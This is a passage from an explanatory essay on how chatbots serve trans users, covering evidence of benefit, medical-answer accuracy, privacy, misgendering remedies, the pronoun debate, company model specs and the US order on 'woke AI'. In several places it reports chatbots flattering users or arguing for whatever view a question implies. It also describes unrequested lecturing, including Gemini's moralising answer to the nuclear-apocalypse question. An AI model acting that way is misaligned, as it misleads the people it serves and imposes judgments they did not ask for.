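Purrble has the best evidence of the four. Researchers randomly assigned people to use it and found no detectable difference in benefit between trans or gender-diverse participants and cisgender participants. The trial shows that a machine can help trans young people and that researchers can run a randomized trial with them. But Purrble can't misgender anyone in a written reply, and its results don't carry over to ChatGPT.

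Studies of the general population are more encouraging. The Advocate's *Can 'AI therapists' help save LGBTQ+ people?* cites a 2023 review in which chatbots reduced depression and anxiety scores by roughly a quarter to a third across 18 studies. Many of those chatbots were designed for therapy or wellbeing, whereas a trans user who gives up on a chatbot has usually been using a general-purpose one.

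A chatbot's replies may also compare well with strangers' replies online. In one study that Shekarchi and colleagues describe, eight language models answered Reddit posts by queer young people and scored higher than the human comments on several measures. The models' replies were supportive but generic, and least adequate for young people from conservative or non-Western backgrounds, who often have the fewest other people to ask.

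*The Impact of Generative Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Bragazzi, 2023) found only seven relevant tools, most of them tested briefly on small samples. More studies have appeared in the three years since, but still none compares AI support with human support for LGBTQ+ young people.

### Health information

Trans people are better represented in research on sexual health. In a Nigerian study in the same 2026 review, 150 people at a clinic used a chatbot about PrEP, medicine that prevents HIV infection. Trans men described it as safer than speaking to staff because it couldn't judge them. In South Africa, 23 of the 44 participants in *A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot* were trans women. Participants liked the chatbot's privacy and convenience but found it slow and repetitive, and most wanted it alongside a counsellor rather than instead of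 one.

A Brazilian project is one of the few to compare a chatbot with human peer educators. Its chatbot, Amanda Selfie, had the persona of a Black trans woman and told teenagers about PrEP. Of those it reached, 25.1 per cent started PrEP, compared with 14.6 per cent of those reached through other digital channels, but peer educators were more efficient than the chatbot at getting teenagers to start. Trans teenagers accepted the chatbot most readily. Losing it would matter to them mainly if no peer educator were available.

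These tools answered a narrow range of questions their developers had prepared for. People can ask a general chatbot anything about transition, but the answers may be wrong. In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) gave four models 38 prompts and had medically trained reviewers judge the answers. Depending on the model, reviewers found 43 to 62 per cent of answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQ+ identity, and 47 to 65 per cent when it didn't. The most common fault was inaccurate or invented information.

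The similar rates suggest that the models were bad at these tasks in general, although the reviewers saw more severe bias in answers to the LGBTQ+ prompts. The researchers also chose many of the prompts to expose known weaknesses, so the rates would probably be lower for the questions people usually ask.

Only five of the 38 prompts were directly about transition care. Three were about puberty blockers, one was about the safest options for vaginoplasty, and one came from a trans man who wanted to know whether testosterone would make him infertile. If the chatbot wrongly tells him it will, he may stop using contraception, and if it wrongly rules out any effect, he may miss the chance to store his eggs.

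The four models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now several generations old. There seems to be no published test of how accurately late-2026 chatbots answer questions about transition care, so nobody can say how much accurate information trans users lose, or how many errors they avoid, by not using them.

### Work and study

Most chatbot use has nothing to do with gender. According to The Advocate, Anthropic analysed 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude and found that only 2.9 per cent touched on emotions. Most users who gave up chatbots would mainly lose help with tasks like spreadsheets and emails.

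Avoiding chatbots could put trans students and employees at a disadvantage if their classmates and colleagues work faster with AI. In a survey of 675 students at two American universities, cited by Shekarchi and colleagues, non-binary students were over-represented among those who had never used generative AI. The survey doesn't show that they got worse marks, and students who write their own essays may learn more. Someone who objects to the pronouns a chatbot uses for them can also write their own cover letters and keep the chatbot for spreadsheets, where it rarely needs to refer to them.

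### What people have instead

Professional help is often hard to get. The Trevor Project's *2025 U.S. National Survey* (2026) covered more than 16,000 people aged 13 to 24, and 44 per cent of those who had wanted mental health care in the past year could not get it. Axios' *LGBTQ+ youth face hurdles to care as politics mires mental health* (2025) reports that 81 per cent of LGBTQ+ young people surveyed in California considered their community accepting, yet half had wanted mental health care and not received it.

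People who aren't LGBTQ+ and people outside the United States also struggle to get mental health care. In England and Wales, only 18 per cent of teenagers with a suspected mental health or neurodevelopmental condition were receiving treatment or support, according to Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*. The average wait for a first appointment is 48 days in the United States and, from a 2022 analysis, 142 days in Germany, according to The Advocate. Finding a therapist who understands trans patients may take even longer. The article's author, who lives in Berlin, writes that his trans friends had more or less given up looking.

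Transition care is scarcer. The Trevor Project's *Breaking Down the Data* reports that 44 per cent of trans and non-binary young people who wanted hormones could get them, and that 26 American states had banned transition care for young people by May 2026. The Trevor Project's *Friends, Family, and Community*, which uses data from 2024, reports that 17 per cent of trans and non-binary young people of colour who wanted at least one form of transition care had been able to get it.

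A chatbot can't prescribe hormones, but it can explain what the law in a particular state allows or help someone prepare questions for a doctor. It might also make taking hormones without a doctor seem safer than it is.

Crisis lines and online communities have shorter waits than therapists. The American 988 crisis line had a dedicated option for LGBTQ+ young people until July 2025, and that option had received nearly 1.6 million contacts by then (The Trevor Project, *988 Lifeline and Crisis Services Use Among LGBTQ Young People*). *LGBTQ+ Youth Crisis Line Is Coming Back Without Trevor Project* (Wise, 2026) reported in August that the option was due to return that autumn. While it was closed, someone who gave up on a chatbot had one fewer alternative.

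One person Ma and colleagues interviewed turned to Reddit when a chatbot's answers didn't help. The chatbot always said he was a great person who should focus on his goals, whereas Reddit users might suggest suing his manager. He preferred advice from people who had been through something similar. But The Trevor Project's *Online Experiences and Mental Health of LGBTQ Young People* notes that online spaces offer community and support but also carry risks, so moving from a chatbot to a forum isn't always an improvement.

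### When staying away protects people

The man who preferred Reddit also trusted chatbots to keep his sexuality secret, whereas a friend might tell someone. After his mother went through his belongings, he felt that a conversation on his phone or computer was more secure. Participants in that study generally knew that company staff might read their chats but weren't very worried about it. They were mainly concerned about people they knew finding out.

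A parent who searches a bedroom may also look at an unlocked phone, and a chat history can contain months of thoughts about being trans. A stored conversation about where to get hormones could be particularly sensitive for a 16-year-old in a state that bans them. People who never type these things into a chatbot can't be outed by a chat history. But a search history or a text to a friend can also out them, so avoiding chatbots protects them only if they don't leave the same record elsewhere.

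Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. In MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, a young person complains that a chatbot "just tells me what I want to hear" and doesn't help with thinking through emotions. The survey behind the article found that when young people sought mental health support, the chatbot did not suggest professional help 41 per cent of the time.

A chatbot's agreement can help a trans teenager whose family keeps saying that something is wrong with them, but it becomes dangerous when the user needs someone to disagree. Ma and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes wrongly assumed a user's surroundings were friendly to LGBTQ+ people, and warned that advice on coming out could put someone with unsupportive parents at risk. Chang and colleagues included the prompt "Explain why prescribing puberty blockers to a trans child is dangerous" and a version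 with "not dangerous" because a model may try to justify whichever view the question implies. A worried parent and a hopeful teenager could therefore get opposite answers, each becoming more certain of their own view.

It is less clear whether chatbots reduce contact with other people. The trans participant in the interviews said they preferred talking to their chatbot after a rejection, and a lesbian participant said she would "just stick to my AI" because no friend would understand. Both had been let down by people, or expected to be, so loneliness may have led them to the chatbot rather than resulted from using it. Chatbot use could still keep them lonely if it takes time they would otherwise spend in a support group, but that concern doesn't apply where no group exists.

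### An isolated user and a well-supported one

Suppose Mia is a 17-year-old trans girl in a small American town. She has told nobody she is trans, her parents are hostile to trans people, and she can't see a therapist without their finding out. A chatbot may be the only thing that calls her Mia. If it starts using her old name and she stops talking to it, she could lose that comfort and her only chance to practise telling someone.

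She is also the user a bad answer could hurt most. She has no trans friend who would notice a mistake about hormones, and she may lose her home if the chatbot encourages her to come out to her parents. The evidence gives her some reason to use a chatbot for company and rehearsal, but very little reason to rely on it for medical decisions or for judging whether her parents are safe to tell. She might well be better off if she replaced it with a crisis line or a well-run online group. She would probably be worse off if she had nothing to replace it with, although no trial has tested this.

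Ewan, a 34-year-old trans man, has an accepting partner, several trans friends and a doctor who knows his history. If he stops discussing his life with a chatbot, he can have most of the same conversations with people who know him better. He is also at less risk if he keeps discussing it with the chatbot, because a friend who has taken testosterone for ten years can tell him when an answer sounds wrong. His main loss would be at work, and he can avoid most of it by continuing to use the chatbot there.

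Ewan's support has gaps, as the figures from California suggest. If his doctor retires and the next appointment is five months away, he may want a chatbot to explain a blood test in the meantime. He would then have more to lose by avoiding chatbots than he did before his doctor retired.

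## Ways to reduce the harm, and objections to them

Developers can stop a chatbot from guessing people's gender, help it stick to what people have told it about their gender, or change how they train and test it. Researchers have tested how some of these remedies change what models write, but apparently not whether they make trans users feel better or keep using the chatbot. Most also have drawbacks, some of them for trans users.

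### One request and three replies

Robin Hale, who runs the payroll at a hospital and used to teach maths, asks a chatbot to turn these facts into a short biography for a conference programme. The request doesn't indicate Robin's gender.

| Approach | Reply |
|---|---|
| Guess | "Robin Hale runs the payroll at a hospital. Before that, he taught maths." |
| Neutral | "Robin Hale runs the payroll at a hospital and previously taught maths." |
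| Ask | "Which pronouns would you like in your biography? I can also leave them out." |

If Robin is a man, the guess is right and he has nothing to correct, but if Robin is a trans woman, it misgenders her, and everyone at the conference may read the mistake if she doesn't spot it. The neutral version works for anyone called Robin, though a page-long biography with no pronouns would read oddly. The question lets Robin give the answer but takes an extra message. The offer to leave pronouns out matters if Robin is non-binary and hasn't told colleagues, because without it Robin would have to choose between coming out in the programme and asking for the wrong pronoun.

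Whether to ask about someone's pronouns depends partly on how likely a guess is to be wrong. If *p* is that probability, *h* the harm of a wrong pronoun, and *q* the nuisance of a question, asking is better than guessing when *p* × *h* > *q*. As an invented example, suppose 40 in 100 people called Robin don't use "he", and two in 100 people called Susan don't use "she". Asking is then better for a Robin if a wrong pronoun is more than 2.5 times as bad as a question, and for a Susan if it is more than 50 times as bad.

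If a chatbot guessed the gender of everyone called Susan, its average error rate would be low, but it would be wrong every time for a trans man who had kept the name. If it instead asked for pronouns only when a name or voice seemed ambiguous, a trans woman might notice that it asks for hers but never for her sister's.

Neutral wording avoids these problems in short texts. For longer ones, the chatbot could write a neutral draft and offer to add pronouns, so users don't have to answer a question before getting a biography.

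### Leaving gender out

The simplest way to stop a model from guessing people's gender is to instruct it not to guess. Sitaram and colleagues turned their native speakers' advice on inclusive writing into instructions for the model that summarised the invented meetings. The instructions reduced misgendering in all the languages tested without making the summaries worse. This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, although it concerns the misgendering of people in a transcript, not of the user.

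Removing a model's ability to detect gender can backfire, as it did in two of the three voice models that Al Ali and colleagues retrained. If the model still writes "he" and "she", it can only guess which to use, so developers would also have to train it to avoid those words.

Neutral wording can misgender a trans woman who has asked for "she", especially if the same text calls other women "she". It therefore works best as a default until someone states their pronouns. In Hebrew or Spanish, a neutral sentence may be awkward or impossible, so this default is often unavailable in the languages where it would help most.

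A chatbot should not leave out everything related to gender, because a trans user in crisis may want the number of a service like Trans Lifeline.

### Asking

Several people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions. In response, the paper proposes, but does not test, having a chatbot answer a vague request by asking which gender to assume and which pronouns to use. The chatbot doesn't need to ask about gender, because someone can give a pronoun for a biography without revealing their gender identity.

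Even a question about pronouns can force a disclosure if users have no way to decline it, and some already hesitate to tell a chatbot that they are LGBTQ+. Most requests, such as explaining a tax form, also have nothing to do with gender, so asking about pronouns first would annoy cisgender and trans users alike. The chatbot could wait to ask until it needs a third-person pronoun for the user, or a gendered form in a language like French.

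One participant in the same study suggested giving "multiple answers to choose from" when gender is involved. Google Translate has done something similar for some phrases since 2018. For example, Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so the program shows both English translations, and the user picks one without having to say anything about themselves. This works for a sentence or two, but few people want two versions of a long letter. Offering two versions also leaves out anyone who uses neither "he" nor "she".

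### Storing names and pronouns

A chatbot that remembers the answer doesn't have to ask again. But the model may not follow a stored setting, as the person who posted *GPT keeps misgendering me* discovered. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that stereotyped small talk can also make a model less likely to follow a user's stated gender.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also used their probe to find which direction in the model's internal numbers corresponded to each gender, then shifted the numbers towards the gender the user had stated. This substantially reduced the effect of the stereotypes. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it has to be applied by companies rather than users.

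A single pronoun setting also doesn't suit everyone. Someone who uses "they" with friends and "she" at work needs a chatbot that can keep the two separate, or a work email it drafts may out them. The product could let users set pronouns for each project or type of document instead of for the whole account.

Old names are harder to deal with. Suppose Dana, whose stored CV uses her old name, Daniel, wants the chatbot never to write "Daniel" again. If the product deletes the old name everywhere, it can't recognise the name when she pastes in another old document. If it keeps a rule that replaces "Daniel" with "Dana", that rule records her change from a man's name to a woman's, and anyone who sees it could guess that she is trans.

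Storing a user's gender identity can put that user in danger. GLAAD points out that some American states restrict trans people's rights and that more than 60 countries criminalise same-sex relationships. It also cites a Stanford study which found that six leading AI companies use people's conversations for training by default, and that some keep those conversations indefinitely.

Companies can reduce the risk by storing only a user's pronoun, such as "she", rather than "trans woman, uses she". An outsider learns very little from "she" alone. This doesn't help someone who uses "xe", because the pronoun itself reveals that they are trans or non-binary. It may be safer for them to type the pronoun each time they need it, but storage is supposed to remove that chore.

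### Correcting a mistake

When a user corrects a pronoun, the chatbot can acknowledge the mistake in a few words, fix every instance in the text, and offer to remember the right pronoun. For Robin, it might write "Sorry, *she*. Here's the corrected biography" and then give the biography. A paragraph-long apology would only delay the text and keep attention on the mistake.

An apology without the correction is worse, and after the third one a user has good reason to stop believing it.

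Nobody seems to have compared short and long apologies from chatbots after misgendering. Such a study would be fairly easy to run, because researchers wouldn't have to misgender anyone deliberately. They could wait for users to correct a real mistake, randomly vary the length of the apology, and record whether the users finish the task and come back the next week. Some users may prefer a longer apology, particularly after a chatbot uses their deadname.

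### Training on more varied text

The people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* often suggested that companies add real testimony from people of different genders and cultures to the training data. One wanted developers to go "out of the way to collect testimonies" instead of relying on "what little exists online".

The same paper cites a test by Bartl and Leavy, who built a small collection of gender-inclusive text called the *Tiny Heap*. They listed 692 English words that specify a gender, such as "showgirl", and replaced them with neutral alternatives. Three language models showed less gender stereotyping overall after further training on this text. The study tested job titles and similar nouns, so it doesn't show that testimony from trans people would improve how models describe them.

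In the closest test for pronouns, Ovalle and colleagues retrained a small model on biographies containing "xe". The model improved but still made many errors. Commercial models now do far better on similar tests, so a developer today would gain more by training them on long texts that mention several people.

Training a model on more text about trans people can make it worse if the text is hostile, as Reddit arguments about trans athletes can be. Developers therefore have to choose the text, and people will disagree with their choices. Testimony also belongs to the person who gave it, and a trans person might gladly tell a researcher about their life but refuse to let a company train a commercial product on it.

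The interviewees also wanted different things from the training. Some asked for equally detailed answers for every gender, and one wanted outcomes to "stay uniform" whatever a person's gender or ethnicity. Others wanted more personal replies. Some complained that ChatGPT gave every story an artificially positive outlook. A developer could easily make this worse by adding only cheerful stories about trans people to the training data.

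### Testing with trans people

Scheuerman and colleagues found within their own team that trans testers noticed things other testers missed. Participants in workshops run by Ungless and colleagues named many harms besides wrong pronouns. Native speakers helped shape the instructions that Sitaram and colleagues tested, and those instructions worked, though the study didn't compare them with instructions that researchers wrote alone.

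*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* proposes involving gender-diverse users when developers choose the data and write the instructions, not only when they test a finished product. It also suggests letting users flag a stereotyped reply during a conversation and propose a better one. Developers could then look for patterns in the flags.

A flag button would collect far more examples than a few workshops, but hostile users could also misuse it. GLAAD describes people using mass reporting to get LGBTQ accounts penalised on social media. If a developer retrained a chatbot on raw flags, an organised group could teach it to stop using trans people's pronouns. Someone therefore has to read the flags before they are used, and reading transphobic replies all day is unpleasant.

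Twenty trans testers can't speak for every trans user. A chatbot designed with American graduates who have been out for years may not suit a teenager in Botswana who has told nobody they are trans. Paying testers helps include people who can't afford to take part for free, but someone who isn't out may not want to be named in payment records.

### GLAAD's recommendations

GLAAD published its advice to AI companies in June 2026. It is an advocacy group, and it bases its five main recommendations on other people's research and its own monitoring, without testing any of them:

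- represent LGBTQ people accurately in the data used to train and tune models
- audit AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, before they make decisions about jobs, loans or housing
- keep trained people in charge of moderating harmful content
- collect as little identity data as possible, don't infer it, and use it only if the person has opted in
- work with outside experts and LGBTQ groups throughout development, and pay them

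None of this advice is specifically about pronouns in a chatbot's replies, but the advice on privacy applies to them directly. A chatbot that guesses Robin's pronouns from Robin's name breaks the rule against inferring identity, and one that stores Robin's pronouns needs permission first. GLAAD also wants users to be able to see, challenge and delete what a company has inferred about them.

GLAAD argues that protecting privacy and building inclusive training data reinforce each other, but they can also conflict. To check whether a chatbot misgenders trans users more often than others, a company has to know which users are trans. It could pay volunteers to share their conversations, though these volunteers wouldn't be typical users.

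Sarah Kate Ellis, GLAAD's chief executive, writes that "neutrality is no longer an option". GLAAD's main example is from April 2025, when Meta had said its AI would "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". GLAAD asked Meta's new Llama 4 model about "unwanted same-sex attraction", and the model mentioned conversion therapy, the discredited practice of trying to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity. Jenni Olson of GLAAD said in an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*) that the first reply had warned against the practice, and that the model suggested it only in answer to later prompts. The example is a good argument against balance on a question where medical bodies agree, but it is less helpful where they disagree or where the question isn't medical.

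Olson compares AI companies to the car makers of the 1970s, who said that fitting catalytic converters was impossible until California required them. But inspectors can measure exhaust fumes, while people disagree about what counts as an accurate portrayal of trans people. GLAAD also advises technology companies and recommends that they pay for advice like its own, so it has an interest in the recommendation, though the recommendation may still be right.

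### The case for using stated pronouns

All these remedies assume that a chatbot should use the pronouns people ask for. Philosophers and campaigners disagree about whether anyone should have to.

Focusing on trans women, Stephanie Kapusta argues in *Misgendering and Its Moral Contestability* (2016) that misgendering can damage their self-respect and social standing as well as their feelings, and that they should be able to contest how other people apply words like "woman" to them. On this view, misgendering can wrong someone who feels no distress at the time, so a diary study that found no change in mood wouldn't settle whether the participants had been wronged.

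In *He/She/They/Ze*, Robin Dembroff and Daniel Wodak (2018) start from the view that it was seriously wrong for the former Australian politician Mark Latham to call Catherine McGregor, a trans woman, "he". They argue that calling a genderqueer person "he" or "she" is wrong for similar reasons. More radically, they argue that people have a duty not to use gendered pronouns for anyone, partly because choosing between "he" and "she" can reveal private information and reinforces the idea that men and women are different in essence.

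The radical claim supports a chatbot that says "they" about everyone. This would protect people who aren't out, and it wouldn't single out trans women, since the chatbot would call cisgender women "they" as well. But a trans woman who has waited years to be called "she" might not be comforted by the fact that the chatbot doesn't call anyone else "she" either.

These arguments are about people who choose their words, so they apply more naturally to the company than to its chatbot, which has no opinion of Catherine McGregor to express. If the company's managers know that the chatbot misgenders trans users and decide that fixing it isn't worth the money, trans users can reasonably take that as disrespect.

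### The case against

Gender-critical writers hold that sex is real and politically important, and that gender identity shouldn't replace it in language or law. The philosopher Kathleen Stock, in *Material Girls* (2021), argues that people who speak of trans women as women are often immersed in a fiction. She thinks this can be harmless and even kind, but she objects to institutions requiring everyone to take part, and to using the fiction where sex matters, for example in sport or in reports of crime.

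In a 2019 essay, *Pronouns Are Rohypnol*, Barra Kerr compares the effect of calling a male person "she" to the Stroop test, in which people are slower to name the colour a word is printed in when the word names a different colour. She argues that using such pronouns makes women slower to recognise a male person as a possible threat. The Stroop effect is well established for colours, but it doesn't show that pronouns make anyone less safe.

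People can make the free-speech objection whatever they believe about sex. American law professor Eugene Volokh wrote in *The Washington Post* in 2016 about guidance under which New York City could fine employers for refusing to use a person's pronouns, including "ze". He objected to the government making people say words that carry a message they may reject. In *Meriwether v. Hartop* (2021), a US appeals court accepted a similar argument from a professor whose university had disciplined him for not calling a trans student "she", and allowed his lawsuit to go ahead.

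The two sides partly disagree about whether "she" marks a person's gender or their sex. Calling a trans woman "he" is a mistake if it marks gender, while calling her "she" is a courtesy that departs from the facts if it marks sex. A chatbot can write Robin's biography without settling this, because a request for "she" is also an instruction about the user's own text, much like a request for British spelling.

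### Addressing, describing and lecturing

The objections are weakest when the chatbot is writing to or about the user, because nobody has to say anything against their conscience and nobody else has to read the conversation. Companies are free to program their chatbots to avoid misgendering users, though a law that forced them to do so might raise the free-speech problem again.

Children are a harder case. In 2022 the Cass Review, an independent review of gender services for young people in England, described social transition as an active intervention because it may affect a child's psychological development. A chatbot that uses a 12-year-old's new name every day takes part in that intervention without knowing the child. But refusing to use the name is also a decision about the child, and reviews of the research have found little reliable evidence that social transition helps or harms children.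 This concern about development is weaker for someone like Mia, the 17-year-old with hostile parents, and doesn't apply to adults.

When a user writes about somebody else, the user's wishes can conflict with that person's. If the user mentions that a colleague called Sam uses "they", the chatbot can do the same. But suppose a user asks only for help with the spelling in a letter that calls a trans woman "he". If the chatbot changes the pronoun, it replaces the user's wording without being asked, but if it leaves the pronoun alone, it helps to produce a letter that may hurt her.

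Who the author is matters here. In a light edit, the words belong to the user, and changing a pronoun in a witness statement could even falsify the evidence. When the user asks for a new summary of a trans singer's career, the chatbot chooses the words, so it has much better reason to use the singer's own pronouns. If a trans woman's sex is relevant, as in an article about sports rules, the text can state that she is a trans woman. That might satisfy Stock, but not Kerr, who objects to the pronoun itself.

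Lecturing means commenting on the user's wording when they haven't asked. The best-known case concerns Caitlyn Jenner, the trans former Olympic champion. According to Gizmodo, right-wing users asked Google's Gemini whether they should misgender her if that would stop a nuclear apocalypse, and it replied that one shouldn't misgender someone. That answer is wrong, even though the question is silly, because almost anyone, probably including Jenner, would accept being misgendered to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

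Lectures can annoy trans users too. One was annoyed when a model kept reminding them that a slur they didn't mind was derogatory. A chatbot can use the right pronouns in its own text without commenting on the pronouns other people use. A short note might still be useful if someone is about to publish an article and doesn't seem to know that its subject has changed their name.

### What the companies have published

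OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to Techyes, a revision released shortly before GPT-4.5 addressed recent ethical controversies such as the Jenner question. That revision, from February 2025, gave "yes" as an acceptable answer to a similar question about misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war. When OpenAI announced the revision, it encouraged models to answer culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully "without promoting any particular agenda", which is a reason for them not to lecture users.

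OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part explains how the model should use conversations and stored memories to infer a user's preferences. A stored note that a user goes by "she" is clear evidence of a preference, so following it fits the new text well.

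Under the same revision, models should also follow relevant social norms, but this guidance is less clear because people disagree about the norm for pronouns. The revision also removes much of the detailed style advice and leaves more to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it similar in philosophy and practice to the old version. The letter that calls a trans woman "he" is a difficult case, and he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in such cases.

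Other companies have published general principles that bear on the question:

- Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, favours neutral terms over loaded ones on contested topics. It also tells Claude to ignore instructions from business customers to demean users, which would probably cover an instruction to misgender them on purpose.
- Google's description of its approach to the Gemini app gives priority to following the user's instructions, within limits.
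- Meta said in 2025 that its AI should respond to a variety of viewpoints without passing judgment.
- xAI's published instructions for its chatbot Grok told it in July 2025 not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

None of these passages mentions pronouns. The first two would support using a user's stated pronouns, and the last two apply mainly to how a chatbot discusses trans people in general.

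In her interview with Hendrix, Olson said that since January 2025 Meta's rules for its social networks have allowed users to call LGBT people mentally ill. Those rules cover users' posts, not what Meta's chatbot writes, but Olson fears that the same attitude could affect the chatbot too.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order on the AI models that federal agencies buy. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI, and lists "transgenderism" among the concepts that DEI brings into models. One of its three examples is an AI model's answer that a user shouldn't "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Gizmodo traces this example to the Gemini answer about Jenner.

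The order, which has no rule about pronouns, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful, prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

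Under that exception, the order doesn't seem to prevent a chatbot from calling a trans federal employee "she" when she has prompted it to. An unrequested lecture about a colleague's pronouns would be much harder to defend. Descriptions of third parties fall somewhere in between. Companies also have some protection if they disclose a model's instructions or specifications, because doing so can meet the order's transparency requirement.

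The order covers only what the government buys, and says the government should hesitate to regulate what AI models do in the private market. It could still affect the public if a company sells the same model to agencies and consumers and decides to be cautious with both. It is unknown whether any company has changed how its chatbot handles pronouns for this reason.

In December 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued more specific guidance to agencies on the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates the order's two principles but drops the words "such as DEI" and never mentions gender or pronouns. Agencies must give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. This resembles the flag button that researchers proposed for stereotypes, but an employee could use it to report a chatbot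 for calling a trans colleague "she". A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

In October 2026, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract wording, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, took a milder approach. In its new contract clause, it cut most references to "unbiased AI principles" and asked contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’*. But it reserved the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

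Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant. She worried that officials could label whatever they disliked as ideological and then refuse to work with the company. Her concern resembles Volokh's, but he worried about the government fining someone for refusing to use a pronoun, whereas here it might punish a company for respecting one. A company selling to the government can't tell from the phrase whether a chatbot that calls a trans woman "she" without being told to is being accurate or ideological.
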